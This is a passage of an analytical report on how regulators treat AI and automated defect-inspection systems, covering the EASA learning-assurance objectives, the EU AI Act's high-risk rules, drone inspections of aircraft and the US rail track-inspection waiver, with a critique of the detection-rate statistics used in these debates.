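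Elen and colleagues also tested a commercial system from the Finnish company Trueflaw on ultrasonic data from welds. It found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, but more than half of its calls were false (precision 0.44). A later version found all the flaws but made more false calls. Engineers have since used a Trueflaw system in a qualified ultrasonic inspection at a Swedish nuclear plant, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*.

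### What does EASA mean by stability and robustness?

EASA's concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for companies that want approval for an aviation AI system. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA does not consider it definitive guidance, but companies can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

Under Objective LM-11, the company should check whether training is stable, meaning that small changes to the training images or their labels, or a different random starting point, don't produce a very different model. Suppose five training runs give detection rates of 94%, 95%, 93%, 95% and 78%. The company could submit one of the 95% models, and that figure might be correct, but retraining for a new product could produce another model with a 78% detection rate.

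Objective LM-12 requires the company to test the stability of the finished model across the whole operational design domain. The company keeps the model fixed and varies the input, for example by adding the amount of sensor noise expected in use.

Objective LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera. It also calls for tests on inputs unlike the training data and for adversarial tests, which look for inputs that could disrupt the model's behaviour. EASA considers mathematical proofs promising but still limited to small regions around individual inputs, as in the aircraft dent experiment.

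LM-14 asks the company to check its "generalisation bound" on the test set. This is a limit on how much higher the error rate in use could be than the error rate in training. EASA gives one such limit:

gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training images, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and d measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit. With 100,000 images, a d of 10,000 and a δ of 5%, the limit is 0.55, so a model with no errors in training could be wrong on up to 55% of images in use. Reducing the limit to 0.05 would take more than 35 million images. Large neural networks can have a far higher d.

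EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to be useful, and suggests calculating them from a large separate test set instead. For 1,000 independent test images, a standard formula gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the measured rate. Like conformal calibration, both calculations assume that conditions in use match those in the sample.

EASA finds this objective harder to apply to unsupervised learning, which works without labelled examples. It initially limits its guidance on such systems to uses at the lower safety levels. Researchers often classify anomaly detectors as unsupervised, so a company that wants to use one for a critical aircraft inspection should ask EASA early how it would classify the system.

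### From an operational design domain to a test plan

EASA asks for tests of ordinary cases, edge cases and corner cases. An edge case has one unusual value, such as very dim light, and a corner case combines at least two. The company seeking approval also has to show that its tests cover every requirement.

Suppose a drone inspects aircraft skin from 1 to 2 metres away, at an angle of 0 to 40°, in 500 to 2,000 lux, with up to four pixels of motion blur. The aircraft may have any of three paints. An engineer could turn this into the following plan:

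| Tests | Settings | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Typical distance, angle, light and blur, on each paint | 3 |
| Edge | One of the four settings at its lower or upper limit, on each paint | 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 |
| Corner | All four settings at a limit, on each paint | 2⁴ × 3 = 48 |
| Outside the domain | Bare composite, 300 lux, a fogged lens | As needed |

The first three groups contain 75 conditions. Detecting 29 flaws without a miss in each would take 2,175 successful trials, so the company will probably have to concentrate the full tests on the weakest conditions.

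Tests outside the domain need a different pass criterion. The system should withhold a verdict or warn the operator, because nobody has shown that its verdict would be reliable. A correct verdict on a fogged image would be weak evidence if the system could not detect the fogging.

The company also has to keep the test set independent. If it fixes a problem that the test revealed, the set may no longer be independent, and EASA warns that the company may need a new one. The same objectives cover changes made after training, such as using less precise numbers so that the model runs faster on a small computer. The company should test the version that will run on the drone.

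### The status of the aviation rules

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The notice, which EASA still presents as a proposal, would establish a general framework in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply that framework to specific parts of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. There is little sign that EASA has published it, so a company can't yet treat the proposed specifications as adopted rules for an aircraft inspection system.

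EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments on it until August 12. Like Issue 02, it is guidance, but it also covers more automated systems and additional AI techniques.

### When is an inspection system high-risk under the AI Act?

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is that the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second is that the system has a use on a list of specific uses, including some in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

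The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) predate that change but interpret a safety function in much the same way. One of their examples is an AI system that checks safety-related parts for wear. The draft also counts false negatives and performance drift as possible malfunctions, so a system that starts missing cracks after a lighting change could meet the second part of the definition.

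The table applies these rules to four invented systems.

| Inspection system | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera built into a lift to detect dangerous rope wear | High-risk | It has a safety function in a product that needs outside assessment |
| Camera that grades the finish of lift doors | Not high-risk | It checks appearance |
| Factory station that inspects car brake discs | Probably not high-risk as part of the car | The station isn't a component of the car |
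| Camera that looks for dangerous cracks in gas pipes | Possibly high-risk | It may be a safety component in the gas supply |

The brake-disc station is the most surprising case, because a missed defect there could be more dangerous than many failures the law does cover. The draft describes a safety component as part of the regulated product, but the station stays in the factory. The station might count as a machine itself, but it would then have to meet both conditions as a machine. The final guidelines could treat such cases differently, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

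A company can't avoid high-risk status for a listed use just by having a person review the results. The European Commission allows exemptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks, and for systems that only improve work a person has already completed. A model used as a second check might be exempt, although ENIQ would still want it to go through qualification.

The main duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for the product route. The European Parliament and Council delayed these duties partly because the technical standards were late.

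Most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply directly to aviation and machinery products. Instead, EU officials have to bring them into the laws for those sectors. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules so that those requirements apply by August 2, 2028.

### What does Article 15 require?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how it measured this accuracy. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. Suggested measures include backup systems and fail-safe plans.

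A fail-safe plan for a camera might be to stop the line when too many images are blurred. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. An inspection system could create such a feedback loop if it added every part it passed, including parts with defects it missed, to its examples of sound parts. Article 15 also covers deliberate attacks, such as tampering with the training data.

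The article doesn't define "appropriate" accuracy for inspection or specify which measure to use. A provider could therefore report only AUROC, which may not change when a new lamp causes many more false calls. Article 13 helps fill this gap by requiring the instructions to also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A buyer could reasonably ask for the miss and false-call rates at the working threshold in each of those circumstances.

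The system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. This exemption might cover a fixed recalibration procedure such as SPARC's, but retraining on whatever images arrive would be harder to justify.

Providers of systems already on the market can also keep selling the same type and model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, unless they significantly change the design. A company could therefore have to choose between leaving a weak model unchanged and improving it but having to meet the full requirements.

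### Advice for other industries

Lloyd's Register's *Guidance note for the use of machine learning and AI in NDE* covers the development, validation and use of these tools for non-destructive examination in marine, offshore and other industries. It keeps responsibility for inspection results with qualified people and organisations. It does not replace any mandatory requirement, including any qualification that a regulator demands.

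The final table compares how the frameworks treat changed conditions. "Not named" means the company has to address the problem under a broader requirement or add a requirement of its own. The EASA column covers the concept paper's objectives on learning and implementation, and the last column covers Lloyd's Register's public summary.

| | ENIQ methodology and RP13 | EASA concept paper | EU AI Act | Lloyd's Register summary |
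|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advisory, unless a regulator requires qualification | Guidance before formal rules | Binding, with high-risk duties from 2027 or 2028 | Advisory |
| Image quality | No image limits; important conditions need stated ranges | Tests with sensor noise, snow and fog | Not named; general resilience required | Data quality, without limits |
| Occlusion | Access restrictions recorded; dirt and temporary obstructions not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
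| New materials | Material and surface finish specified; changes may need new evidence | Not named; tests on unfamiliar inputs | Not named; data must suit the setting of use | Not named |
| Updates | Frozen model; qualification body assesses technical changes | Checks after changes; possibly a new test set | New assessment after substantial modification, with an exception for planned learning | Not named |
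| Monitoring in use | False-call rate and site experience; no alarm limit | Outside these objectives | Provider must monitor the system after sale | Human oversight, without a monitoring method |

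## What have regulators accepted in aircraft and rail inspection?

There is little sign that any regulator has let software clear an aircraft or a stretch of track from photographs without a person's judgement. Aviation regulators have accepted drones for taking the photographs. On American railways, the biggest recent decision concerns lasers that measure rail position, a different task from recognising defects in images.

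### Who judges the photographs of an aircraft?

After lightning hits an airliner, staff search its skin for small burn marks, many of them high off the ground. Delta's *Industry first* describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the airline's plan to use drones for these checks. The drone flies around the aircraft taking photographs, which trained technicians and inspectors use to decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly.

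The FAA accepted Delta's drone inspections in early 2024, after the airline submitted its evidence in autumn 2023, according to Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution*. Delta's engineers compared drone inspections with traditional ones across different shifts, technicians and types of aircraft, and invited the FAA to watch. The drone takes a set number of overlapping photographs, and staff review every one. Delta can do this outdoors as well as in the hangar at three of its bases, so the light can vary a lot.

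The Swiss approval is harder to interpret. Jet Aviation (2024), a business-jet services company, announced that Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) had approved its "automated drone and AI technology" for general visual inspections, which are regulated checks for defects on the aircraft's surface. But Donecle, which makes the drone, described the same decision as an approval of "automated drones" and didn't mention AI.

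Jet Aviation's brochure *AI Drone Inspections* describes software analysis that an inspector then validates. Dejan Borota, who runs the rival drone company Mainblades, told Aviation Week that current approvals still require people to look at the photographs. The Swiss approval therefore covers image capture and seems to allow AI as an aid. There is no public evidence that FOCA measured how well the AI finds damage.

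It also matters whether the inspector looks at every photograph or only those the software flags, because an inspector who sees only flagged photographs can reject false alarms but cannot find anomalies the software missed. Jet Aviation has launched a US service for unregulated work, such as checks before a sale. The software picks out possible anomalies and an inspector confirms them or marks them as false, according to Corporate Jet Investor's *Jet Aviation launches drone-based AI aircraft inspections in the US*.

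Airbus tested Donecle's drone before adding it to the A320 maintenance manual as an alternative way to check for lightning damage. AviTrader's *Donecle announces new AMM task for A320 aircraft* describes a three-year programme that included laboratory tests on panels with several paint schemes. Five airlines on three continents then inspected aircraft both manually and by drone, and Airbus shared the data with the FAA and EASA.

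| | Delta | Jet Aviation | Airbus A320 manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted use | Checks after events such as lightning strikes | General visual inspections | Lightning checks on the upper parts of the aircraft |
| Final judgement | Technicians and inspectors | Inspector | Inspector |
| Role of AI | None announced | Suggests possible damage | None described |
| Public comparison with manual inspection | Time only | None | Method described, but no detection results |
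| Poor images | No published limits | No published limits | No published limits; several paints tested |
| Surfaces not seen | Photographs overlap, but no coverage figure | Drone photographs "almost all" external surfaces | Belly and undersides of the wings need another method |

An approval for one aircraft doesn't carry over to others. When Airbus approved drone checks of the A320, regulators had not approved drone lightning inspections of Embraer jets, so mechanics at a Dutch repair company still had to do the final check themselves (Aviation Week, *Drones Finally Approved For Lightning Checks, Dent Measurement Next*).

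### Faster, but how accurate?

Published comparisons with manual inspection are mostly about time. Delta's drones photograph a narrow-body aircraft in under 90 minutes and a wide-body in under two hours, while manual inspections average about 16 hours. Delta also expects staff to reach decisions up to 82% faster. These figures don't measure how many burn marks each method found or missed.

Jet Aviation's brochure advertises detection of defects "down to 1mm²", but doesn't give the probability of detecting a defect that small. The claim would be true even if the system found only one in ten of them. A manager at the Dutch repair company told Aviation Week that its software was already more reliable than a human inspector, but gave no figures.

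Review speed might affect accuracy too. An inspector checks about 1,000 photographs of an A320 in one to two hours, depending on experience and how dirty the aircraft is, which works out to 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per photograph. Borota says Mainblades' users take 20 to 30 seconds. The two companies' photographs may differ in size and detail, but it would be useful to know whether the faster reviewers miss more.

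Donecle's chief executive, Matthieu Claybrough, wants AI to remove the easy photographs, perhaps 500 out of 1,000, so that technicians can concentrate on the rest. In ENIQ's terms, the AI would be a filter, and it would need a quality gate to stop it from removing photographs too blurred to show a burn mark. Claybrough doesn't expect AI to be fully qualified to complete inspection tasks until around 2028.

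Singapore's aviation regulator said it had received no request to use AI in drone inspections. A company that wanted to do so would have to show results similar to or better than an aircraft engineer's.

In 2026, it is clearer that the use of inspection drones has spread than that approval of AI has. DroneLife (2026) reports that Donecle has more than 40 drones in 15 countries. According to Cardoso (2026), in *Japão testa drones autônomos para inspeção de aviões*, Japan Airlines was testing the company's drones in September and considering them for inspecting lightning damage and paint. In *Autonomous Inspection*, Ransick, Gatto and colleagues (2026) describe how Boeing and the drone company Proxim have used AI damage detection on C-17 military transports in Hawaii, but present it as a way to augment inspections.

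### What does the US rail waiver allow?

US rules require people to inspect most busy main track twice a week. The Association of American Railroads asked to reduce this to twice a month. On December 5, 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2025) granted a five-year waiver that allows one visual inspection a week.

In return, a railroad must run a track geometry measurement system over the main track and sidings at least once a month. The system measures features such as the distance between the rails, their relative height and their alignment. BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, mounts its system under locomotives, where angled lasers take measurements every foot (Vantuono, *FRA Restores ATI Waivers. It's About Time!*). Software compares the measurements with legal limits, but does not search photographs for cracks or missing fasteners. Railroads may also submit camera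 data, though the waiver doesn't require it.

The main conditions are:

- A qualified person reviews all the measurements, and staff verify each defect on the track.
- The railroad protects trains from serious defects as soon as it confirms the data, and from all others within 24 hours. A serious defect is one that would lower the track by two or more speed classes.
- The system must find no more than 2.0 defects, and no more than 0.1 serious ones, per 100 miles tested.
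- If either figure is too high, twice-weekly visual inspections resume the next week and continue until both are back within the limits.
- The railroad reports every month on defects, derailments and any sections that missed an inspection.

The limit on serious defects is strict for a small group of lines. If a railroad tests 500 miles and finds one serious defect, its rate is 0.2 per 100 miles, so it has to go back to two visual inspections a week on the whole group.

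This is a planned fallback with a measured trigger and a set response, but the trigger is based on the condition of the track, not the accuracy of the system. If a faulty sensor stopped detecting defects, the recorded defect rate would fall and the railroad could keep its reduced inspections. The FRA partly addresses this risk by requiring a record of whether the equipment was working, and it may run its own measuring cars over the same track.

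Union Pacific began using the waiver in March 2026 and BNSF in April. CSX followed on July 1, as Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* said it would. Norfolk Southern's track through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on August 2, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Four trains derailed near there in 2026, two after that date. But Norfolk Southern says it has not reduced visual inspections in the region, so these derailments aren't evidence about the effect of reducing them.

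The same problem weakened the earlier trials. The FRA notes that several railroads in its test programmes, which started in 2018, never did fewer visual inspections than required. In 2023 it concluded only that automated measurement had potential safety benefits. Under the waiver, if a railroad keeps doing the full number of inspections, the FRA will not accept its data as evidence that fewer are safe.

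### Why is 4.54 against 0.01 not a detection rate?

The most quoted figures in the dispute come from BNSF's two-year test. Automated measurement combined with fewer visual inspections found 4.54 defects per 100 miles, compared with 0.01 for manual inspections, according to *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press report in The Hill.

Neither figure is a detection rate, because neither accounts for how many defects were present. BNSF was also arguing specifically about geometry defects, such as rails that are slightly too far apart. Lasers can measure these defects, which a person in a passing truck may not notice, but the person can see a rotten tie.

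Suppose 100 miles of track have five geometry defects and 20 rotten ties. The lasers find 4.54 of the geometry defects and none of the rotten ties, or 18% of all the defects. An inspector finds 0.01 of the geometry defects and 18 of the rotten ties, or 72%. The lasers find 454 times as many geometry defects as the inspector, but the inspector finds about four times as many defects overall.

Inspection frequency can also distort the rate of defects found per mile inspected. Suppose eight new defects appear on 100 miles of track each month, and both methods find every defect. A measuring car that covers the track once a month finds eight defects per 100 miles inspected. An inspector who covers it eight times a month finds an average of one, because staff have already repaired the defects found on earlier passes.

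The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, the union that represents track inspectors, cites counts that point the other way. BMWED took these from the railroads' submissions to the FRA:

| Railroad and period | Defects found by people | Geometry defects among them | Defects found by automated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before the waiver | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before the waiver | 645 | 16 | 35 |
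| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | Not given | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | Not given | 90 |

These figures aren't detection rates either. Only 2% of the defects that people found on BNSF were geometry defects, so most of the gap comes from problems that the lasers don't measure. For geometry alone, the automated systems found more than four times as many defects as people did, which is still far from 454 times. People also found more of the serious geometry defects on BNSF, at least 42 compared with the automated systems' ten. Inspectors pass over the track more often, and some of the defects they found may have been on crossovers, where the waiver doesn't require automated measurement.

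A fair comparison would have both methods inspect the same track independently, followed by a slow inspection on foot to establish which defects were there.

### What can't the lasers see?

The union says the systems can't detect a cracked rail, rotting ties, shifting stone under the track or vegetation growing into the path of trains. Its president, Tony Cardwell, called the technology "a glorified tape measure". The union also argues that inspectors who see the same track twice a week notice subtle changes and can recognise several small faults that together might derail a train.

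The railroads reply that they don't need to see every fault directly, because a rotten tie or loose stone eventually lets the rails move, and the lasers detect the movement. Norfolk Southern adds that inspectors in its 18-month test had more time to look for what the system can't find, and that the company still sends people out after storms and floods.

The reply is reasonable for ties and stone, although it means waiting until the fault has moved the rails. It is much weaker for a cracked rail, which can stay in line until it breaks, and for vegetation, which may not move the rails at all.

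BMWED's claim that automated systems can detect only 26% of track defects is questionable. Elsewhere, the union describes the other 74% as a share of the defects that human inspectors identified, which leaves out geometry defects that people missed. The union has a stronger case on disclosure. It says the two railroads that first used the waiver supplied summaries instead of the full measurements, and that no Union Pacific group had complete automated coverage in the baseline period. Without those records, outsiders can't check whether a defect was there when the system passed.

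The union has accepted that automated track inspection cars find more defects than visual inspections, as Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports. It wants railroads to use the cars more often, but objects to using them as a reason for fewer visual inspections.

### How have cameras performed on real track?

Joint bars are the steel plates that bolt two lengths of rail together, and a broken one can derail a train. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Video System for Joint Bar Inspection* (2006) reports field trials of a truck that used four cameras to look for cracks in joint bars. The system is 20 years old, so its error rates are weak evidence of how current software performs, but few later trials have published as much detail.

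The cameras recorded a line of pixels for every 0.5 mm of travel, so a vertical crack 0.1 mm wide would fill at most a fifth of a line's width. In the first trial, the researchers ran the detection software on the images afterwards. They attributed most of its false calls to scratches, grease and mud, and changed the software before the second trial.

| | April 2005 | September 2005 |
|---|---|---|
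| Joint bars inspected | 35,000 | 9,750 |
| Bars flagged | 60 | 251 |
| Cracks confirmed | 3 | 98 |
| Share of flags that were real | 5% | 39% |
| False calls per 100 bars | 0.16 | 1.6 |

The FRA called the second result acceptable because about 40% of the flags were real cracks. But the system made ten times as many false calls per bar as in the first trial. The share of correct flags rose because confirmed cracks were more than 100 times as common on the second track.

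To estimate the system's miss rate, the researchers examined 1,700 randomly chosen images and found 20 cracks, three of which the system had missed. That is 15%, but with so few cracks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The estimate also leaves out any cracks that mud or stones hid from the camera, as with the buried rail fasteners.

Vegetation, high stones and debris caused a second problem by setting off the laser sensors that detected joint bars, which made the system take extra images. These sometimes slowed the computer so much that it failed to capture real joint bars properly. Those bars could therefore go uninspected, and a miss rate calculated from the captured images would not include them.

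Better software can't find defects that the camera doesn't capture. MxV Rail (2008), a railway research organisation, considered automated visual inspection a significant improvement on manual checks, which cover less than half of each joint bar. But it noted that cameras can only show defects that are fairly large and on the outside of the bar.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has since put cameras on one of its own inspection cars. Its *Machine Vision Data Products for the Automated Track Inspection Program* (2021) describes software that looks for cracks and missing bolts in joint bars, and a newer tool that collects images of switches for inspectors to examine. The algorithms for finding switches still needed more training data to reach an acceptable error rate. The FRA gave no field miss or false-call rates for either task, and no results for dirty or partly covered track.
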